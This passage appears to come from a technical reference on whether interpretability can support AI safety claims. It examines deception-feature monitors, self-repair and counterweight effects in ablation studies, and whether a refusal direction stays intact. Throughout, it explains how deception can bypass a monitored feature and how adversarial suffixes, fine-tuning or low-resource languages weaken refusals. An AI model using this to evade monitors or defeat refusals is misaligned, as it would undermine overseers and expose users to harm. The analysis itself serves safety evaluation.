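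More informative results exist for small models, though they concern other properties. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) tests a verifier on small updates to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The guarantee that the verifier accepts no unsafe update depends on estimated Lipschitz constants. Without such estimates, the guarantee covers updates with at most 17,408 adjustable parameters, but the GPT-2 updates had 147,456.

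*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check explanations of how a model performs a task. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies a component that the researchers built to close quotation marks, not the mechanism the model learned. The proof covers only a specified set of inputs, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. None of this work bounds a deception latent's activation over all inputs to a production model.

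If a model can receive only a small, fixed set of inputs, a developer can test them all to find out whether any activates the feature. For example, if the model receives only forms with one of 1,000 customer names, one of 12 months and a day from 1 to 31, there are 372,000 possible prompts, and the developer can measure the feature's activation on each. If the claim also covers the model's responses, this works only when the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Adding a free-text field of ten tokens would make a complete check impossible.

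## Other routes to the same behaviour

Even a deception feature that fires reliably on known lies might not fire on every lie, because the model may have another way of producing them. The necessity premise rules this out by stating that the behaviour cannot occur without the feature. It comes in three strengths:

- **Necessary on the tested inputs**: on these 100 prompts, the model stops deceiving when researchers ablate the feature.
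- **Necessary in this model**: no input makes this model deceive anyone while the feature is inactive.
- **Necessary in any model**: every network that deceives has to use such a feature.

An ablation experiment supports only the weakest version of the claim. An inactivity claim requires the version about this model to hold, at least for the inputs the model will receive in deployment. The version about any model is false in general, because developers can train a model to keep a behaviour while a monitored feature stays inactive. If it were true, a developer could reuse a detector on later models without retesting it.

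### Redundancy, self-repair and independent routes

Suppose components A and B can each make a model deceive, and the developer monitors only A.

| Arrangement | Effect of ablating A | Reading of A when the unmodified model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| **Redundancy**: A and B are both active every time, and either is enough | The deception continues | Active |
| **Self-repair**: B takes over only when A is missing | The deception continues | Active |
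| **Independent routes**: the model uses A on some inputs and B on others | The deception stops on A's inputs and continues on B's | Inactive on B's inputs |

With redundancy or self-repair, ablating A makes it look unimportant, even though A is a good monitor because it is active whenever the model deceives. If the routes are independent and all the test prompts happen to use A, ablating it stops every lie. A then looks necessary, even though monitoring it would miss all the deception that goes through B. The same question arises for refusal, which more than one direction can mediate.

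Most of the experiments on this subject concern harmless tasks such as copying a name, where researchers can measure each component's contribution precisely.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-studied example is in GPT-2 Small. Each attention module in a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads in total. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how these heads complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A few "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, don't normally do this but take over when researchers disable the name movers.

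Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the margin between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", which was 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating the three main name movers lowered the margin only to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Anyone who ablated only one group would have underestimated how much it matters.

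A backup can also be impossible to recognise in the intact model. Suppose A outputs 1, B outputs 1 − A, and an irrelevant component C always outputs 0. While A is intact, B and C both output 0, and removing either changes nothing. B outputs 1 only when A is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that in some such cases, measuring components one at a time in the intact model cannot distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

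Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure dropped to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

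The method also gave weaker positive results elsewhere. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to know the main route already. It finds components that take over on the same inputs, but would not find a separate route that the model uses on different inputs.

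A backup component can also produce the behaviour itself on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the backup name movers can move names themselves on more general text. A monitor that read only the three main name movers might work well on sentences about Mary and John but miss name-copying elsewhere. If a deception feature has a backup, the developer has to check whether the backup ever acts when the main feature doesn't.

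### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the change in each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's top answer.

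In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. The effect was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with the later layers together restoring about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's contribution explained 92% of the variation in how strongly the later layers responded. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

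Some of the restored score did not come from any layer taking over. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely answer, and after an ablation they lowered it by less. McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to explain the difference. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is the contribution of the component that researchers ablate and f is the response of a later component:

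```
erasure:      f = −x, so y is 0 with or without x
self-repair:  f = 0 while x is intact, and x's usual value once x is gone,
              so y always equals x's usual value
```

Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both the erasure model and the self-repair model. In the erasure model, x had no net effect on y before the ablation, whereas in the self-repair model it did, and another component took over that effect when x was ablated.

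Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole layers, using general text and models from several families. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads, in models of different sizes, but it was rarely complete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next in the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

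One cause Rushing and Nanda identified is rescaling. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the activation, so everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head raises the scale by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure a rough indication.

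Another cause is what they call anti-erasure. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. They traced much of this to a few neurons on each prompt, but the neurons differed between prompts. For one head they studied, no neuron was among the ten most active in the repair on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

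### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already pushing against it in the intact model, and that the ablation merely releases that push. They call such components counterweights.

Researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for a large part of the verdict.

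An ordinary ablation compares only two states, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues instead treat any change to the core as a dose. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

```
λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)
```

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 2. Setting the activation to 0, as many ablations do, gives the true statement a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. An experimenter who meant to delete the neuron's signal would have pushed both verdicts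 towards "false".

The researchers then measured how much each later component r contributes to the correct verdict at different doses. To do so, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a straight line:

```
E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ
```

Here own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope γ_r measures how the component responds to the core's signal. The slope is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which is a component that passes the signal on.

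One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B that promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it worked against the correct verdict, with a contribution of −2.1 summed over a true and a false statement. With the core fully inverted, its contribution was +1.1. If the contribution changes linearly with the core's signal, removing that signal would raise it by 1.6, to about −0.5. Someone who saw only the rise might call the neuron a backup, even though it would still work against the correct verdict.

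Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If the components switched on only when the core's signal was lost, their contributions would instead stay flat and then rise. The model's weights alone also partly predicted the strength of the response. In each model, components whose inputs aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

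This is good evidence that much apparent repair in this task is a fixed response, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. The main experiments cover one true/false task, measured at a single token. The researchers picked components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The intermediate doses also can't rule out some other smooth curve, and the responses level off beyond a dose of −1.

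Ahmad and colleagues also tested the heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The measurements of Gong and colleagues are compatible with both this result and the description of the backups as dormant, although the two seem to conflict. A head with own = 1.7 and γ = −1.1 would contribute 0.6 in the intact model and 1.7 with the signal removed, close to the rise Gong and colleagues measured for the backups as a group. This shows only that the pattern can fit, because they measured direct contributions and Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects. The backups also responded more strongly as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, as expected if the response is proportional.

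A fixed response can also be invisible in the intact model. If own_r and γ_r are equal in size and opposite in sign, the component contributes nothing at a dose of 1, so it would look irrelevant until someone changed the core.

### How much of the verdict the core carries

The experiment also tests directly whether the core is necessary, since it measures how much of the verdict remains without a correct signal from the core. When the researchers swapped the core's values in Llama, the margin for the correct answers, summed over a true and a false statement, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 52.7%. The drops in the other models were up to 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues describe these percentages as the core's share of the total effect.

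The figures may make the core seem more important than it is. If the researchers had swapped every activation in the model, it would have given each statement its partner's verdict, and the margin would have gone from 7.78 to −7.78, a drop of 200% by the same formula. Swapping the core produced just over a quarter of that change.

After the swap, every model still favoured the correct answer on average, for both true and false statements. The core was therefore not necessary for the verdict even on the tested statements, although the researchers had identified it as the part that mattered most. The signal also reaches the answer by another route, which supported the remaining margin and was apparently active all along, so this is a case of redundancy.

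### Reading an ablation result

If researchers ablate a deception feature and the model still deceives, a backup may have taken over or a counterweight may have weakened. A backup is another component that can do the feature's work, and it may do so alone on other inputs. If a counterweight weakened, no component took over, and the deception continued because its remaining support was enough against less opposition. The feature isn't necessary in either case. To find a backup, researchers have to look for components that become more important after the ablation, but if a counterweight weakened, they have to look for components that supported the deception before it.

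Suppose that setting the feature to zero stops the deception. If zero is far past the feature's usual value when the model is honest, the result shows that a strong enough push along the direction can prevent deception, but not that deception requires the feature. A fairer test would set the feature to its value in a matching transcript where the model is honest, and try intermediate values too.

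A latent that is often at zero in honest text avoids part of this problem, since zero is then a normal value for it.

Neither result covers inputs that nobody has tried, which was a critic's worry about Anthropic's 2024 sketch. Researchers can look for independent routes by searching for prompts on which the model deceives while the feature is ablated, then running those prompts on the unmodified model. If the feature fires there, the ablation has only exposed redundancy or a backup, and the monitor would have worked. If the unmodified model deceives and the feature does not fire, the claim that this model needs the feature to deceive is false.

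### A deception circuit in Qwen3-4B

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) applies interventions of this kind to deception. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. With transcoders, researchers can graph how features in one layer influence features in the next.

Lim and colleagues put a secret word in the instructions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and told it to keep the word hidden. The user then asked for the word, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld it. They traced the graphs by hand from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and kept features that could flip an answer when steered. This gave 112 features, and the ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of 100 prompts.

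Steering these ten features downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering just two of them, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the same effect. Other pairs from the top ten worked in 45.8% of cases on average. Lim and colleagues conclude that deceptive behaviour depends on a small set of recurring features.

The result is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks, because the intervention was more than an ablation. The researchers subtracted five times each feature's activation, leaving it at minus four times its original value. They tried no other strength, so the experiment doesn't show whether setting the features to zero would have been enough.

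Steering upwards made the model withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. If the features simply represented an intention to conceal, turning them up should not have made the model reveal the word. Strong steering in either direction may disrupt the model's ability to follow the instruction to keep the word secret, in which case it would answer the question. The control features can't settle whether this happened because they came from the same list of 112 features, all of which the researchers had chosen for flipping answers.

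The behaviour is also very different from the deception that safety arguments are about. Keeping a password confidential when told to is ordinary obedience, and a model can do it without saying anything false. At most, the experiment shows that these features are necessary on 100 similar prompts. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, by contrast, turning down deception-related features in a Llama model mostly failed to stop it from lying.

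### Whether deception has to pass through a bottleneck

A defender of the necessity premise can accept that single features have substitutes and still argue that some processing does not. To deceive its operators strategically, a model has to keep track of what they believe, what belief it is trying to produce in them and how they might find out. If all such reasoning has to pass through one limited part of the network, developers could monitor that part without needing to know every route into or out of it.

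*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers the best evidence for such a bottleneck. Gurnee and colleagues call it a global workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

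In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder outside it. Swapping the inside part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part, scaled to the same size. That smaller effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space later.

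The model's reports about what it was thinking of therefore seem to go through a bottleneck. The study also found that suppressing the J-space impaired the model's more complex internal reasoning, but left it able to speak fluently and make many automatic inferences. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-space. This is encouraging for detecting planned deception, because planning is the kind of reasoning that suppressing the J-space impairs.

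Deception may not always go through the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts. A coding assistant could plausibly insert a certain flaw out of habit without using the J-space. The J-space also accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

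In another of the study's experiments, a concept affected the output without appearing among the top J-space readings. The model read a passage whose continuation had to be in the past tense. When asked to predict the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among those readings. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The model used the property in both cases, but it was available for report only when a question called for it. Likewise, "deception" might never appear among the top readings even when a model takes into account that its user will be misled.

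A model could also plan a deception using concepts that each look harmless, such as the user, the test and the deadline. The researchers consider their method's picture of the workspace approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The bottleneck reply is therefore strongest for deception that requires the model to reason in several steps without writing them down, and weakest for deception that has become routine.

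## What an intact refusal direction shows

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when nothing in the training data is harmful, so a developer who has just fine-tuned a model might check its refusal direction and report that it is intact. Unlike an inactivity claim, this claim is about something good that seems to be present. What it shows about the model's safety is limited by what "intact" means and by how much of the model's refusing depends on that one direction.

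### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared many candidate directions and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals, and the models also gave answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe. Adding the direction caused refusals on 100 harmless instructions.

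Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although their scores on a test of truthfulness dropped consistently. The stable scores make it less likely that the models stopped refusing only because the intervention had damaged their general abilities.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description. They also present their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a study of the best way to find it.

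One of their results suggests that refusal depends on more than this direction. On another benchmark of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 13B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 61% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it gave harmful answers to only 6.9%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such drop; its rates were 75% without a system prompt and 79% with its default one. At least in the Llama 2 models, something in how the model responds to the system prompt can evidently keep it from complying even when this direction is removed.

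### Three meanings of "intact"

A developer who calls the direction intact after some change to the model could mean any of the following:

- **Match**: the direction recomputed from the changed model points the same way as the old one. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two.
- **Projection**: harmful requests still extend far along the old direction, and harmless ones don't.
- **Effect**: adding or removing the direction still changes how often the model refuses.

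The toy example from the start shows how these can occur separately. Harmless requests had an average activation of (1, 1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 1, 5), so the unit refusal direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). The averages project onto this direction at 1.4 and 6.4. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the projection exceeds 4. The table shows what three changes would do. In the table, "Effect" means that adding 5 units of the old direction makes the model refuse a harmless request.

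| Change to the model | Match (cosine) | Projection of harmful requests | Effect | Refuses harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful average moves to (1.6, 1, 1.8) | 1 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| Harmful average moves to (4, 6, 5) | 0.71 | 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Later layers now need a projection above 20 | 1 | 6.4 | No | No |

In the second row, the difference between the averages has shrunk from length 5 to length 1 but still points the same way. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the match is perfect even though the model no longer refuses. In the third row, harmful requests now also differ from harmless ones along the second coordinate, perhaps because fine-tuning made the model represent their topic more strongly. The recomputed direction has turned by 45 degrees, but the later layers still read the old one, so refusal is unchanged. A developer who relied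 on the match alone would wrongly conclude that refusal was intact in the second case and damaged in the third.

Averages can also mislead because they leave out the spread. Suppose the projections of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve, with averages 5 apart. If the standard deviation is 1, fewer than 1% of harmful requests fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If fine-tuning raises the standard deviation to 5, about 31% do, even though the averages haven't changed. Anyone making a claim about projection therefore has to report the gap relative to the spread.

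The invented intactness claim near the beginning of this reference tested match and effect, and would have needed a separate bound on projection.

### What a cosine of 0.95 leaves out

A cosine of 0.95 sounds like near identity, but the remainder is larger than it sounds. If u is the old unit direction and v the new one, then v is 0.95 u plus a part at right angles to u. Since v has length 1, the length x of that part follows from Pythagoras:

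```
0.95² + x² = 1
x = √(1 − 0.9025) = √0.0975 ≈ 0.31
```

The angle between the two directions is about 18 degrees. Let w be the unit direction of the perpendicular part, so that v = 0.95u + 0.31w, and suppose the later layers now respond to v. A harmful request with a component of 6.4 along u and none along w has a component of 6.1 along v, which is nearly the same. But if the request also has a component of −10 along w, its component along v is 6.1 − 3.1 = 3.0. This is below the threshold of 4, so the model would fail to refuse, even though a developer measuring along the old direction would still see 6.4.

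Whether this matters depends on how much the activations vary along w, which the cosine does not measure. Chance is also a weak baseline for judging a cosine of 0.95. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even quite different directions can score far above chance. A better baseline is the cosine between two directions computed from separate samples of prompts in the unchanged model. If that is also 0.95, sampling variation alone could explain the 0.95 measured after fine-tuning, but if it is 0.99, the direction has changed.

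### An unchanged direction that stops responding

Text added to a prompt can reduce how strongly a model's activations align with the refusal direction, without any change to the model. Arditi and colleagues examined an adversarial suffix, a string of text added after a request to stop the model from refusing it. They gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused. Activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instructions stood alone or had a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment dropped to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

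They traced part of the cause to eight attention heads that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead. The analysis covers only one model and one suffix. The weights were the same in every run, so the refusal direction was fully intact in the sense of match, but this did not stop the suffix from working.

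### More than one direction controls refusal

Other directions can also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without affecting harmless conversations.

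They found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every combination of two perpendicular basis directions with no negative weights, and a five-dimensional cone is defined the same way with five. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, and within the Qwen family this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models.

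The basis directions of a cone are perpendicular, but removing one can still affect another. Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means from the activations. This also weakened the difference in means in later layers, because the layers in between had mixed the two. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction does not change how closely the activations align with the other in any layer. Several refusal directions met this condition approximately. Each had less effect than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together weakened refusal more than removing the difference in means.

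An optimiser might find directions that can control refusal but that no real input ever uses. To check this, the researchers searched for adversarial suffixes that weaken one of the independent directions. They found some, and these stopped the model from refusing in 36% of cases, so text input alone can affect at least that direction. The researchers could not rule out further regions that control refusal.

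If a model uses several directions to refuse, refusal can fail even when one of them is intact. Suppose a model refuses when its projections onto two directions add up to more than 6, and harmful requests initially project to 4 on each. If fine-tuning leaves the first at 4 and lowers the second to 1, the sum is 5 and the model complies. A developer who checked only the first direction would miss the change.

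### Refusals of different kinds

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, the part of one direction perpendicular to the other is 0.87 times its full length.

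Despite these differences, steering Gemma 2 9B along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The categories mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human. Refusal rates could not differ much between directions at these strengths because the model refused almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. One explanation, based on sparse autoencoders, is that the directions share a core of latents, with further latents for particular styles and topics.

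One test of whether a refusal direction is intact is to add it and see whether the model refuses. If adding any of 11 directions causes refusals, this test is easy to pass, and passing it does not show that the direction is the right one or that it still resembles the original.

The effect of removing a direction depended on which requests it was computed from. Removing a direction computed from safety-related requests stopped 12.5% of previous refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped between 70% and 87%. The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the same paper that removing it makes refusals of safety-related requests collapse, and with the large effects that Arditi and colleagues found for a single direction. The choice of prompts, layers and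 token positions may account for the gap. Whatever the cause, two developers could apply the same general method to the same model and disagree about how much removing "the refusal direction" reduces refusals. The study covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of these two steps at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers a chat system adds after the instruction, group mainly by whether the model will refuse.

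The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Steering along either could make a model refuse harmless instructions, so a test of refusals alone would not have distinguished them.

They therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model an instruction, asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, where the right answer is "No", steering along the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now judged the instruction harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction may promote words typical of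 refusals, including "No". This would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that the direction carries surface signals of refusal more than a judgement about harm.

The distinction may also explain an apparent conflict. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppresses their refusal direction, and noted that earlier researchers had found a representation of harmfulness that such suffixes barely change. Both findings can be right if the two teams measured different things. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, whereas persuasive rephrasing can make the model represent the request as harmless.

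An intact refusal direction gives no protection in the second kind of failure, because nothing activates it. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify harmful instructions that models had accepted. It flagged 94% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. By this measure, the two newer models had often failed to recognise the harm.

### The same direction in other languages

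Translating prompts is one way to test whether a direction that works on some inputs also works on others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. The refusal directions computed in different languages were roughly parallel, and removing the English direction sharply reduced refusals in the other languages.

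The models nevertheless refused far less often in some languages. With 572 harmful prompts per language, the share that each model complied with was as follows:

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

In Gemma, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. The direction could therefore still control refusals in Yoruba, even though the model's own activations often failed to trigger them.

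Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their measure of separation doesn't fully support this. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

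Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied where refusal fails in 18 languages and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the refusal mechanism in languages with little training data as "intact but untriggered". For languages such as Hindi and Turkish, a probe on the activations could usually tell harmful from harmless prompts, even under conditions where the model often complied with the harmful ones. However, the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance in the late layers, so in those languages the representation of harm itself had broken down.

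They also fitted five-dimensional refusal cones to English activations. Only the first direction of each cone separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages, while the others were nearly useless or slightly counterproductive outside English. If the extra directions contribute to refusal in English, refusal in other languages may have less redundancy. The diagnosis depends partly on a fixed threshold for when refusal should occur. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal, but in Qwen they had a stronger one.

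English prompts alone can't show that a model's refusal direction is intact for other languages. The same model can pass the test in one language and comply with most harmful requests in another, even though the direction is nearly the same in both.

### What fine-tuning changes

Developers would most often want to claim that a refusal direction is intact after fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways fine-tuning might erode refusal. Activations for harmful requests might move away from the refusal cone, which would weaken their projections onto it, or the cone itself might rotate, which is measured by the angles between the old and new subspaces. These two measurements correspond to projection and match, applied to several directions at once. A third measurement is how far training on the new task pushes activations along the cone's dimensions, particularly away from refusal.

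Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found a case in which the original model's direction worked better than one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that others had fine-tuned on medical text. The model still refused all 100 ordinary harmful prompts, but an automated search for adversarial suffixes succeeded 31% of the time. The researchers amplified the part of one layer's output that lay along a chosen direction. The attack then succeeded 4% of the time when they used the original model's direction, and 25% of the time when they used the recomputed one at the same layer.

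The old direction had evidently kept its effect, as the third row of the toy table would predict. But the comparison between the old and new directions is imperfect, because the researchers read the old one at the last token of the prompt and the new one at the fifth from last. The layer and token at which their method finds the strongest direction can shift during fine-tuning, so a developer who recomputes the direction at the old position might see a poor match and wrongly conclude that the old direction is gone.

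Harmful training data can end refusals more thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful instructions with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful instructions, yet their internal harmfulness signal on those instructions was almost unchanged, and the researchers report a similar result for the refusal representation. Either later layers had stopped responding to these signals or something else had outweighed them. Adding the refusal direction from before fine-tuning to the fine-tuned models might have shown which.

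*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports larger internal changes in models trained on harmful code generation. Across five models, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Representations related to harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4 degrees (a cosine of 0.58), so if their length stayed the same, they would still extend 58% as far along the old direction. A classifier that depends only on which side of a midpoint a request falls could give the same answers after such a turn, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. They also used different training data and measures.

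With a defence applied during training, the average turn was only 20.4 degrees, a cosine of about 0.94. The opening probability was then between 0.34 and 0.77, a recovery of 63% to 83% of what undefended training had destroyed. Refusals were therefore noticeably weaker than before, even with a cosine close to 0.95. These angles concern harmfulness, not the refusal direction, but they are a reason not to treat such a cosine as a pass mark.

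### What an intact direction supports

If match, projection and effect all hold on a stated set of prompts, then on those prompts the change has not erased the refusal direction, stopped harmful requests from activating it or stopped it from affecting the model's replies. This is useful to know because it rules out, for those prompts, one way of losing refusals that is well documented and easy to cause.

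Finding the refusal direction intact removes only part of the risk that a model has lost its refusals. Suppose 10% of fine-tuned models have lost their refusals in some setting that matters, and the check would catch 30% of those and pass every other model. Of 1,000 models, 70 that have lost refusals would pass along with 900 that haven't, so a pass lowers the chance of lost refusals from 10% to 7.2%. If testers extended the check to more directions, more languages and known jailbreaks, and it then caught 80%, a pass would lower the chance to 2.2%.

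For ordinary harmful requests, a developer can also test refusal more directly by sending the requests and counting the refusals. The internal check is most useful for detecting a shrinking margin. In the toy model, the average projection of harmful requests could drop from 6.4 to 4.5 while most requests stayed above the threshold of 4. A refusal test might show little change, but the developer could see from the projections that a bit more fine-tuning, or a mild jailbreak, could push many requests below the threshold.

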